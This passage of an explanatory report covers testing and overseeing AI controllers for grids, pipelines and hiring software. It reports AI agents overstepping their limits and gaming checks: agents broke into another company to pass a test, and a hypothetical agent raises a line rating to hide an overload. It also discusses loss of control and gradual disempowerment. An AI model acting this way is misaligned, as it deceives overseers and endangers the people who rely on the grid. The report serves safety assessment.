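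Neither explanation requires an agent that seeks power. The July agents broke into another company just to get a pass mark. For a buyer, the two explanations differ mainly in who can fix the problem. A utility can correct its own configuration, but if the tendency comes from the model's training, the utility can only contain it or choose a different supplier.

A utility could also recreate the conditions of July by accident. Suppose it tells an agent to keep every line within its limit without disconnecting any customers, and then a storm makes that impossible. A dispatcher would disconnect some customers. An agent whose training discouraged giving up might instead raise a line's rating in the database, which would hide the overload from the screen while the line continued to sag. The instructions therefore need to give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as handing the problem to the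 dispatcher. A utility will learn more by asking a supplier what the agent does with an impossible task than by asking whether its aims are safe.

Agents are also harder to keep within their authority when they run for a long time. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them stay within bounds. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. A test run may last hours or days, but a grid agent could work for months and would still have to follow restrictions it was given months earlier.

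### What stands between an agent and the equipment

The July agents attacked software connected to other software. A grid also has relays, crews and dispatchers, and a pipeline has relief valves. The relays and valves work regardless of what an agent commands, which is a strong reason to doubt that a rogue agent would quickly wreck equipment. It also makes a break-in at a technology company weak evidence about what an agent could do to a substation.

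The reply is weaker for other kinds of harm. Protection systems are designed to protect equipment, and opening a breaker unnecessarily doesn't damage any, so relays would not stop an agent from blacking out a healthy district. Relays can also worsen a disturbance when many act together, as happened in Spain when plants disconnected themselves. And some modern relays accept new settings over a network, so an agent with access to those settings could weaken the protection meant to restrain it.

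Human operators are a barrier only if they have time to act and know what the agent is doing. Stix and colleagues add that future systems might persuade poorly informed staff to grant them more access. That remains speculative, but an honest request can also be persuasive. If an agent correctly reports that it could restore power faster with control of ten more breakers, a tired manager may agree without asking what else those breakers supply.

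Hiring has no built-in equivalent of a power grid's protective relay. If a screening agent starts rejecting everyone with a foreign degree, no separate system will stop it after a hundred rejections unless the employer has built one.

### Depending on a system that behaves well

An organisation that no longer has a usable fallback can also lose control of a system that never exceeds its permissions. Sahoo and Shenk's *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a general form of this, in which authorities keep their legal powers but lose every independent means of stopping a system. Good performance can make loss of control more likely. One route that Carlucci and colleagues list is a supervisor who stops checking a system's output because it has been right for so long.

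One way to measure dependence on an AI system is to compare the time needed to restore the old way of working with the time the process can wait. On a power grid, automatic devices would maintain balance for a while, but people would have to take over dispatching within minutes, so they must already be in the control room and know the grid's current state.

An employer can wait days or weeks to screen applications, and doing it by hand may take less work than it seems. The clients of pymetrics received about 27,000 applications each over roughly four years. At five minutes per application, reading them would take about 560 hours a year, or a third of one recruiter's time. The average client was therefore using the software to save money and could have gone back to human screening at modest cost. A company with a million applications a year would depend on the software, because it would need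 about 50 full-time recruiters to replace it and would have to find them before it could fill its vacancies.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that dependence could also spread through a whole society. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems need human workers. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes and labour has to keep them fairly content, and an unpopular policy needs officials willing to carry it out.

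If AI does the work instead, people lose both kinds of influence. AI may also respond to existing incentives more effectively than people did, including harmful ones. Problems in each part of society then worsen problems in the others, for instance when companies use their wealth to change the rules that restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of human influence could be permanent, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

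The part about human workers fits hiring better than the grid. Recruiters make different mistakes, and an applicant whom one dislikes may appeal to another. That variety disappears when many employers use the same model. The public influences the grid mostly through regulators, governments and public inquiries. A dispatcher could refuse an improper order, such as cutting off a hospital before a profitable factory, while an AI might obey it. But so few people work in control rooms that their refusal was never the public's main protection.

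The claim about incentives also fits hiring, since an employer can measure the time that screening software saves but not the good candidates it loses. A more capable AI that pursued the time savings could lose even more of those candidates. A grid operator's incentives are closer to what the public wants, because everyone notices a blackout. But an operator rewarded for low costs still has a reason to run with thin reserves, because doing so saves money on every day when nothing goes wrong.

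Kulveit and colleagues seem to overstate the pressure of competition for both cases when they expect it to drive the whole process. ERCOT has no rival, and a company is unlikely to fail because it spends a third of a recruiter's salary on reading applications. Convenience probably explains more of the delegation in hiring than the threat of bankruptcy. The pressure is more serious for a very large employer and for the companies that sell power to the grid, which compete with each other.

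Kulveit and colleagues argue that once managers expect AI to do a job, they have less reason to train people for it. Suppose a control room has 20 dispatchers, loses two a year, and needs two years to train a new one. Its managers stop recruiting because they expect an AI dispatcher in five years. When it arrives, ten dispatchers remain. If the AI then proves unreliable and recruiting resumes, the number will fall to six before the first trainees qualify. The control room would depend on an unreliable system because its managers stopped recruiting before AI had made any decisions there.

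One utility in that position could hire dispatchers from its neighbours, but if they had all stopped training dispatchers at the same time, there would be nobody to hire. This is a small example of how one organisation's dependence can reinforce another's without any lobbying or manipulation.

Experience with grids or hiring cannot test the last step, from dependent organisations to a permanently powerless humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in such a chain needs its own evidence. Someone who doubts the conclusion can still accept that the early steps describe a real risk to a control room.

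### Whether institutions can take a decision back

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating to AI does not by itself disempower people if they keep the right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. Their paper is conceptual and includes no case of a utility or employer withdrawing an AI. But the three conditions are easy to check locally, and organisations usually keep the right to decide longest. For example, a contract may still let an organisation cancel an AI service 20 years after the last person who could do the job has retired.

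Institutions reversed course in 2026, which is evidence that delegation to AI does not always increase. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. Anthropic also suspended live internet access. New York's order to its utilities shows a regulator starting to ask questions before any AI has caused a blackout there.

These reversals were also fairly easy. OpenAI could stop a test without cutting off anyone's electricity, and both companies acted after an embarrassing incident. It is harder to withdraw an AI that has saved money for five years without causing trouble, especially if the only reason is that staff might no longer manage without it. Bengio and colleagues expect competition to push organisations towards cheaper safeguards, and Stix and colleagues expect it to give AI wider access in critical settings. Tkeshelashvili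 and colleagues think control is more likely to be lost gradually than all at once.

If they are right, an organisation may not be able to identify a particular day when it lost control. But it can record the last day people did the work without the AI, how many people it took, and how many of them still work there.

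## Testing an AI controller before it runs a grid or pipeline

A hazard analysis lists ways in which an AI controller could do harm, but an operator has to test its own controller to estimate how often it would fail. Testing can start with recorded data and move closer to the real equipment in five stages:

- Historical replay feeds the AI recorded data from past operations.
- A simulator calculates how the grid or pipeline would respond to the AI's actions.
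- Hardware in the loop connects real control devices to a simulated process.
- Shadow mode runs the AI on live data and records its decisions without carrying them out.
- Limited live authority lets the AI control a small part of the real process.

Before each stage, the operator should write down what result would stop the project, because after two years of work staff will find it much easier to explain away a bad result.

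### Replaying past events

In a replay, engineers give the AI the readings that a control room once received and compare its answers with what actually happened. They must use recordings the AI was not trained on. A pipeline company could mix readings from ruptures, such as Enbridge's 2010 spill in Michigan, with readings from harmless column separations. This test is inexpensive and would catch a model that dismisses every alarm.

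Replay suits forecasts and leak alarms better than control, because recorded data doesn't change in response to the AI's actions. Suppose the AI would have slowed a pump at 14:00. The pressures recorded after that come from a line where nobody slowed the pump, so engineers cannot tell whether the AI's choice would have helped. Accurate forecasts also don't guarantee good control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a research review, found that studies rarely connect a model's accuracy to the energy it saves.

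The company should stop if the AI misses an accident that a simple rule would have caught, such as the Michigan rupture.

### Running a simulated grid

Engineers use simulators to train many AI controllers as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method introduced earlier, the program receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, learns to favour actions that led to higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out that researchers cannot train the program on the physical grid, because it has to make mistakes to learn.

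RTE, the French grid operator, started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to encourage research on AI grid controllers. Trained agents keep a simulated grid running, mostly by switching lines or rearranging the connections inside substations. They can also change the output of generators, which costs more. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition. Each agent was tested on 24 simulated weeks that it had not seen before and could act every five minutes. A run ended as soon as any customers lost power. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times, and in the other, the share of renewable energy varied.

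An agent scored 0 if it kept the grid running only as long as the grid would have run without intervention, 80 if it completed the week, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. The best average score was 59.26 against the opponent and 51.06 with varying renewables. The organisers' rule-based program scored about 25 against the opponent.

The average scores don't show that the leading agents failed in the weeks when a real operator would most want help. In the track with an opponent, they all failed in the same nine of the 24 weeks, almost all of them in winter, when demand was highest. In the other track, they all failed in the same seven weeks, which all had a high share of renewables.

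The results also give only modest support for machine learning over simpler methods. A program that simulated the effects of 200 preselected actions and used no machine learning came second in the renewables track with a score of 49.32, less than two points behind the winner. The leading trained agents also simulated their options before choosing one, so part of their success came from those simulations.

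One team scored 10 points lower on the organisers' hidden test set than on the weeks used for feedback. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) notes that researchers often tweak their methods to suit a particular competition. A utility should therefore keep its final test cases secret from the supplier.

Agents have since become much better at running a small grid. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested them on a grid with 14 substations in four-week runs. The best agent avoided a blackout for 98.43% of a run on average, compared with 91.80% for the best earlier learning method tested and 10.5% for doing nothing. If the failed runs ended halfway through on average, about 3% of runs still ended in a blackout, or roughly one blackout every two and a half years of operation. The 98.43% is also probably too high, because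 it averages the best point reached in each of four training runs.

Larger grids are much harder to control. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark designed with grid operators, tested several standard learning methods on simulated months. The best method kept a grid with 14 substations running for 99% of the month, but none kept grids with 36 or 118 substations running for more than 29%. Some of the larger grids also had unexpected line failures, which the small one did not. The researchers limited training to 48 hours and did not include the most advanced methods, so 29% is not necessarily the most that learning methods can achieve. More worryingly, when they penalised one method for breaking safety limits on the small grid, it ran the grid worse and still frequently broke the limits.

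Marchesini and colleagues also list ways their simulator is unrealistic. Real transmission grids can have thousands of connection points. The simulator disconnects lines at random, so it does not test the full N-1 criterion. It also disconnects a line after a short overload, which real operators do everything they can to prevent.

### Testing emergencies in a simulator

An agent in these competitions has five minutes between actions, but some emergencies allow only seconds. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems*, trained a controller to disconnect customers when voltage fails to recover after a short circuit. They used a synthetic model of the Texas grid with more than 3,000 connection points. At each of 258 places, the controller could disconnect up to 20% of the demand every tenth of a second. They compared it with the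 kind of relay utilities already use, which disconnects customers by fixed rules when local voltage stays low.

Huang and colleagues tested the controller on 56,000 combinations of fault and operating conditions that they had not used to train it. On average, it disconnected 26% less demand than the relays. After one fault near Dallas, the controller disconnected about 1,300 MW and restored the voltage to the required level, while the relays disconnected more than 1,750 MW and failed to restore it.

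According to the abstract, the controller did better than the relays in 99.7% of the tests, but the detailed results do not support that figure. They show it doing better in 94.1% of the 37,038 test cases that required disconnecting customers, and in 99.74% of the cases used in training. The AI therefore did no better than the relays in about 2,170 test cases. It also disconnected customers in 48 of the 18,962 cases that required no disconnection. At that rate, a grid with 100 such faults a year would have a needless power cut about every four years. Huang and colleagues kept the relays as a slower backup, which can help if the AI disconnects too few customers but cannot prevent it from disconnecting too many.

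This test is far more demanding than most. For example, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems*, Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained a controller on nine scenarios and tested its response to new faults with only one scenario. Even so, the more demanding test drew its Texas operating conditions from two summer months, and each of its scenarios contained only one short circuit. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how the controller would handle a winter storm that damages several lines.

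*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) covers outages that spread, using 1,000 simulated cascades on each of two test grids. On the larger grid, the trained controller only slightly reduced the amount of demand disconnected, because its reward gave more weight to stopping the cascade from spreading than to limiting that loss. A utility should therefore score a controller on the losses identified in the utility's own hazard analysis, whatever reward the supplier used to train it.

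A related US project came closer to testing on a real grid. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *High Performance Adaptive Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-based Real-time Emergency Control (HADREC)* (2023), researchers tested their controller on a 20,000-point model with data from the utility PacifiCorp, and it responded about 20% faster than current practice. The project's milestones end with connecting the controller to commercial monitoring software and include no test on control hardware or a live grid.

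An operator should stop at this stage if the AI does worse than the present arrangement in any emergency where the backup could not limit the harm, even if the AI's average performance is excellent. The operator should also vary the simulator's assumptions, such as line ratings and how customers' equipment responds to low voltage. If small changes reverse the result, the AI has probably learned the quirks of the simulator.

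### Language models on grid tasks

Researchers have mostly tested language models on engineering studies, where nobody needs an answer within seconds. In *GridMind* (2025), language models chose which calculations to run and specialised software did the arithmetic. The quality of the solutions was similar across models, though the speed varied, so most of the accuracy probably came from the software.

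Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026), in *PowerAgentBench-SS*, gave agents a grid, a set of tools and a limited number of checks. The agents had to find the most dangerous combinations of outages and propose remedies, and a hidden program recalculated their answers to test whether they were physically valid. The agents differed in how well they found the worst outages, whether they wasted checks, whether they backed their claims with evidence and whether they formally submitted a report at all. A test that marked only the final answer would have missed many of these differences.

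Both studies compare language models with one another, so they don't show that an agent does better than the engineers who do the work now. Neither tests live control. A utility that wants to go further should test the agent on each emergency many times, because a language model's output can vary. The utility should stop if any run produces a dangerous command that nothing else would block.

### Connecting real control devices

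In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the AI sends its commands through the same devices it will use in service, while a computer simulates the pumps or power lines. The test can reveal commands in the wrong units, a local controller that reverses the AI's changes, or a device that ignores a second command while still carrying out the first.

It also shows whether the AI gets its data in time. The Texas controller used voltage readings from 468 places and could act every tenth of a second. On an ordinary SCADA connection, which sends readings every two to six seconds, it could have taken 20 to 60 actions before getting data on the effect of the first. It would need faster meters, and engineers would have to test what it does when some of them stop reporting.

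The process is still simulated, so a wrong assumption about the pipeline or its customers will go undetected at this stage. A test bench also has only a few devices, while a grid has thousands. The project should stop if a command ever arrives too late to be safe, or if the AI can delay or block the protection system. Engineers can often fix the connection, but they then need to repeat the test.

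### Shadow mode

Shadow mode exposes the AI to conditions that simulators tend to leave out, such as a meter that technicians have removed for repair. Engineers compare its decisions with those of the operators on duty. The operator may be the one who was wrong, so someone has to review each important disagreement. Reviewers should also check some cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same thing.

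Like replay, shadow mode cannot show what the AI's actions would have caused. Six months in shadow mode is also unlikely to include the worst emergencies. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) points out that some critical tasks are so rare that a staff member may never perform them in their career.

The Japanese company ENEOS Materials went a step beyond shadow mode before it let an AI control part of a chemical plant. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the company trained the AI on a simulator, and engineers then reviewed its behaviour. If they could not easily explain an action, or the energy saving was unclear, the company trained the AI further. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they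 accepted.

During the six months when operators approved or rejected the AI's advice, the company could see the real effects of the advice they accepted, but not of the advice they rejected. When the AI later gained direct control, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Reviewing its advice had evidently not prepared them for everything it would do.

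An operator should stop the project at this stage if the AI recommends something that would have broken a safety limit and nobody can explain why. A long run of agreement on quiet days should not outweigh that.

### Limited live authority

The ENEOS plant is the strongest of these cases of direct AI control. Operators there had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. An AI from Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, took over both valves on 17 January 2022. It ran them for 35 days without an operator taking over, and the plant produced nothing below standard in that time.

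The trial then continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the AI used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 the AI had been running for more than four years without problems caused by the model, according to an ENEOS manager quoted in Control Global.

These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage. The baseline was the plant's earlier manual operation, so some of the saving could come from other changes at the plant. Neither company describes a deliberate test of a rare emergency. The plant also kept its alarms and interlocks, which are fixed rules that shut equipment down. The companies do not say how often an interlock had to act, so outsiders cannot separate the AI's reliability from the plant's.

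Of the live trials here, this one most resembles running a pipeline, which also has valves, pumps and continuous flow. But people could manage the column by adjusting two valves every 15 minutes, so it tolerates mistakes better than a long oil pipeline, where one badly timed command can cause a pressure surge. A pipeline company could start with a task where mistakes matter similarly little, such as letting the AI adjust the speed of one pump within a narrow range.

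Cooling systems also tolerate mistakes. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by researchers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites, compared with the usual controls. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says each test ran for about three months in the mild season between summer and winter. The trials therefore missed the hottest days, when a cooling failure would matter most.

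The survey does not count Google's earlier data-centre cooling system as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it may have used another kind of predictive control. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* cites field evidence that learned cooling controllers do worse when conditions change, and notes that simulations overstate performance when they simplify the computing load.

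A live trial should end at once if the AI acts outside its permissions, if its actions cause a protection system to step in, or if staff try to take over and cannot.

### How many hours prove that failures are rare

The 3/n rule used earlier for accident-free years also works for hours, if the hours are independent. After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the hourly failure rate is 3/n. To show that a controller fails less than once in ten years (87,600 hours), an operator therefore needs 262,800 hours, or 30 years, without a failure.

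| Time without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| One month (730 hours) | One every 10 days |
| The first ENEOS trial (840 hours) | One every 12 days |
| Four years (35,040 hours) | One every 16 months |
| 30 years (262,800 hours) | One every 10 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 30 years to about 47.

Operators can shorten the wait by running many copies of the controller at once. Thirty similar pipelines would accumulate 30 years of operation in one year. A simulator is faster still. The 2020 competition gave agents 30 minutes of computing time for 24 simulated weeks (about 4,000 hours). At that pace, an agent could complete 30 years of operation, or 262,800 hours, in a day and a half.

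But simulated hours are evidence only about failures the simulator can produce. Before July 2024, a simulator of the Virginia grid would probably have kept the data centres connected after a third voltage dip. An AI tested in that simulator would not have met the problem, however long it ran. If the pressures or power flows measured in a live trial differ from the simulator's predictions, the operator should give the simulated record less weight.

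Parallel copies of one model do not provide fully independent evidence. If the model mishandles the day the clocks change, all 30 controllers will fail at once, and 364 good days at 30 sites will not have revealed the problem. Hours at a single site are not fully independent either, since each hour of a calm night tests much the same thing. The 56,000 Texas tests combine 280 fault locations with 200 sets of operating conditions, so they provide less information than 56,000 unrelated emergencies would.

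Counting the emergencies a controller has handled is often better than counting its hours of live operation, which mostly show how it performs on ordinary days. To show that a controller mishandles fewer than one severe storm in 100, an operator needs about 300 storms without a failure. A site with two severe storms a year would need 150 years to reach that number. Only a simulator can supply that many, so the evidence about rare emergencies will depend mainly on the simulator's accuracy.

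### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations apply only if the controller stays the same. Retraining a model may change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. A language model may also behave differently after someone rewrites its instructions or gives it a new tool.

An operator that updates its controller every month will never have more than about 730 hours of experience with the current version. Even with no failures in that time, the operator could not rule out an average of one failure every ten days. Changes to the plant have a similar effect, because the old tests did not include a newly added pump or data centre.

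Yokogawa's 2023 announcement about the ENEOS plant said that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that a new version began work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the first trial. The two statements may refer to different shutdowns. If the version did change in April, the 840 hours were run on a model the plant no longer uses. Anyone relying on the four-year record should ask how long the present version has been running.

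Some evidence still applies after an update. The operator still knows how accurate its simulator is and whether its control devices pass on commands correctly. It can rerun the replays and simulated emergencies automatically, then run the new version in shadow mode beside the old one and investigate where they differ. But it should restart the count of live hours and give the new version less authority until it has a record of its own. It should also keep the old version ready to use. The ENEOS staff, who were building a new model, said they could go straight back to the current one if the new one did not work.

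## Testing a hiring system before it screens applicants

Testing hiring software carries less risk than testing a pipeline controller, because an employer can run it on old or invented applications without affecting anybody. Judging the results is harder, since rejected applicants leave no performance record.

A test has to establish whether the score predicts good work, and whether it stays the same when only an irrelevant trait changes, such as the applicant's name. Both checks are needed because random scores would treat every group equally but be useless, and software that predicted performance well could still mark people down for their names. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that most researchers have concentrated on fairness between groups.

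### Whether the score predicts good work

An employer cannot tell how well hiring software chooses from the performance of the people it hires, because it never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Suppose the software recommends 100 of 1,000 applicants, the employer hires them all, and 80 do well. The software appears to be 80% accurate, but if 720 of the 900 rejected applicants would also have done well, the employer could have expected the same result from choosing 100 applicants at random.

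Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives another example from bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases them.

Testing a score against the records of existing staff can also make it look less predictive than it is. If everybody the employer hired scored above 0.9, the differences between their scores may be too small to predict who does the job better, even if people who scored 0.2 would have failed at it.

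Employers and researchers often judge hiring systems by whatever outcome they can observe. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) measured applicants' quality by hiring and offer decisions, which it had only for people the firm had interviewed. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, lists a candidate-search tool that raised its click-through conversion rate by 17% in a nine-day trial. That evidence comes from a company's private logs, and clicks measure what recruiters liked, which may have little to do with who could do the job.

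A model that learns from managers' past hiring decisions will tend to copy their prejudice. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) explains how a model that learns from employees' performance can instead favour the group the managers were prejudiced against. Suppose a manager hires White applicants whose expected performance is 60 out of 100 but requires 75 from Black applicants, judging partly from unrecorded interviews. The Black employees will then outperform White colleagues with similar CVs, and a model trained on those records will rate Black applicants too highly. An employer that knows its managers were prejudiced therefore still has to measure which group the software favours.

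The most direct check is to interview a random sample of the applicants the software would reject alongside those it recommends, without telling the interviewers which are which. With 100 applicants in each group and about 30% passing overall, the pass rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 650 interviews in each group. Few employers will want to pay for that many, but without at least a smaller test they are relying on the supplier's word that the software works. If the rejected applicants pass about as often as the recommended ones, the employer should not buy the software.

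### Whether the software recognises the better CV

Castleman and colleagues devised a cheaper partial check. They took 186 real job advertisements and used language models to write a CV that met the requirements of each. They then removed one to three required qualifications, or added one to three preferred ones, to make pairs in which one CV was clearly better qualified. The table shows how often four of the nine models they tested picked the better CV. The ranges cover CVs written by two different models.

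| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The models could also decline to choose, and for most of them this accounted for more than 80% of the errors. Declining does little harm if a recruiter then reads both CVs. But many screening systems have to produce a ranking, and strong applicants for a competitive job probably differ by one qualification more often than by three.

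Newer models would probably score higher, so the method is now more useful than the figures. An employer can generate pairs from its own advertisements and repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. The test should include real CVs, because the models scored an average of nine percentage points lower on them. Passing is only a minimum requirement. An applicant counts as better only if they have everything the other has and something more, so the test cannot show whether the software would rightly prefer ten years on a hospital ward to a diploma.

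### How a paired-résumé experiment works

Economists developed this method to study people. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. To test software, researchers submit the same CV twice, changing only the name, so any difference in the result comes from the name.

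Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, put 24,024 such pairs to each of 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest, GPT-3.5, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The gap between groups measures only part of the problem. GPT-3.5 gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, or about 6%, although the applicants were equally qualified. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did so in 15% of pairs, but its gap was only 3 points, in favour of Black names. A system could have no gap and still let names decide thousands of applications, half in each direction. An employer should therefore check both the gap and the share of pairs that get different answers. It should also test pairs of names from the same group,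 to find out how many of the differences are related to race.

Small tests can easily miss a gap. If a share d of the pairs get different answers, the margin of error on the gap is about 2√(d/n) for n independent pairs. With d at 6%, 1,000 pairs give a margin of about 1.5 percentage points, which could hide a gap as large as those Gao and colleagues found in most of the models they tested. Getting the margin down to half a point takes nearly 10,000 pairs. Invented applicants cost very little, so a supplier has no good reason to test only a few hundred.

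### What the main experiments found

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how similar two texts are. The study added names to 554 CVs, compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and selected the 10% of CVs most similar to each description. It ran one test for each model and occupation, 27 in total. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests, the figure people quote most often, and Black names did in 8.6%. Men's names did better in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. White men's names did better than Black men's in every test.

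The 85.1% figure is a share of tests and doesn't measure how much more likely a White applicant was to be selected. With so many comparisons, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

The result also depends on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in written text as the Black men's names, roughly matching the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding largely to how common a name was. That would still disadvantage many Black applicants in practice, but a supplier would need to know the cause to fix it.

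A larger experiment produced a different pattern. Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100, as they explain in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All five gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

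An earlier version, *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), covers GPT-3.5 in detail. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than White men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. Differences this small would pass the US test for adverse impact. Testing only for racial differences would also have missed most of the problem, because Black applicants as a whole scored just 0.07 points lower than White applicants.

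In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, with CVs and transcripts of recorded interviews. They made eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rated the applicants from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. When the researchers replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

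*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that a model can look fair in a simple test and not in a realistic one. The researchers told several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to discriminate. When the instructions contained little else, the gaps between Black and White applicants and between women and men almost disappeared. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, those three models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points, and the gap in Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap was about 12 points averaged over four versions of the instruction not to discriminate, and up to 15 points with a single version. Every gap that appeared favoured Black applicants over White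 ones or women over men, and removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Marks works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the models that showed a gap.

The models in these four experiments are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the most recent evidence, from Gao and colleagues, none of the models released since 2024 significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for either race or gender. But the researchers gave the models little more than a job title, an employer and a short profile, turned off reasoning in the newest OpenAI models, and asked for a one-word answer. The models Karvonen and Marks tested also looked fair in a simple setting, so an employer should not assume that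 GPT-5.4-mini would stay neutral with a full set of hiring instructions.

### Why the experiments disagree

Three of the experiments included GPT-3.5, and they reached three different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-3.5 had to do | Whom it favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answer yes or no to a short invented profile | White applicants and men |
| An and colleagues | Score an invented CV from 0 to 100 | Women, and White men over Black men |
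| Gaebler and colleagues | Summarise a real teaching application, then rate it from 1 to 5 | Women, and minorities over White applicants |

The tasks differed, and the versions of GPT-3.5 may have too. Gao and colleagues conclude that bias changed direction between generations of models, but their only evidence for the earlier direction is GPT-3.5, which favoured women in both of the other experiments. Their results for newer models are better supported than their account of how those models came to differ.

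The form of the answer alone can change the result. When Karvonen and Marks asked the three commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering, the racial gap caused by Meta's details disappeared. The gap came back when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The cut-off score can also change which group does better. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications, Black and Hispanic applicants got the top rating more often than White ones. White applicants did better when a 4 was also enough to pass, and the groups were nearly equal when the pass mark was 3. These estimates are imprecise, and real differences in qualifications could explain part of the gaps. Still, a small difference in scores affects only people close to the cut-off, so moving the cut-off changes who is affected.

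A supplier's statement that its model is unbiased is therefore of little use unless the supplier also gives the instructions, job and cut-off used in the test. An employer should run the paired test with its own settings and repeat it after changing any of them.

Reading a hiring system's explanations is no substitute for testing it. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when they altered only the applicant's apparent race or gender. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who checked it would have found no sign of the bias.

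Removing names does not solve the problem either, because other details reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university alumni group to anonymous CVs, using either the historically Black Howard and Morehouse or the mostly White Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by altering the models themselves. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read texts about Black and White people, and used the average difference to find a direction that represented race. While the model screened applicants, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction, and did the same for gender. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every case, and usually below 1. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a general knowledge test. An employer that rents a model over the internet cannot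 make this change itself and would have to ask the supplier.

### Errors that have nothing to do with race or gender

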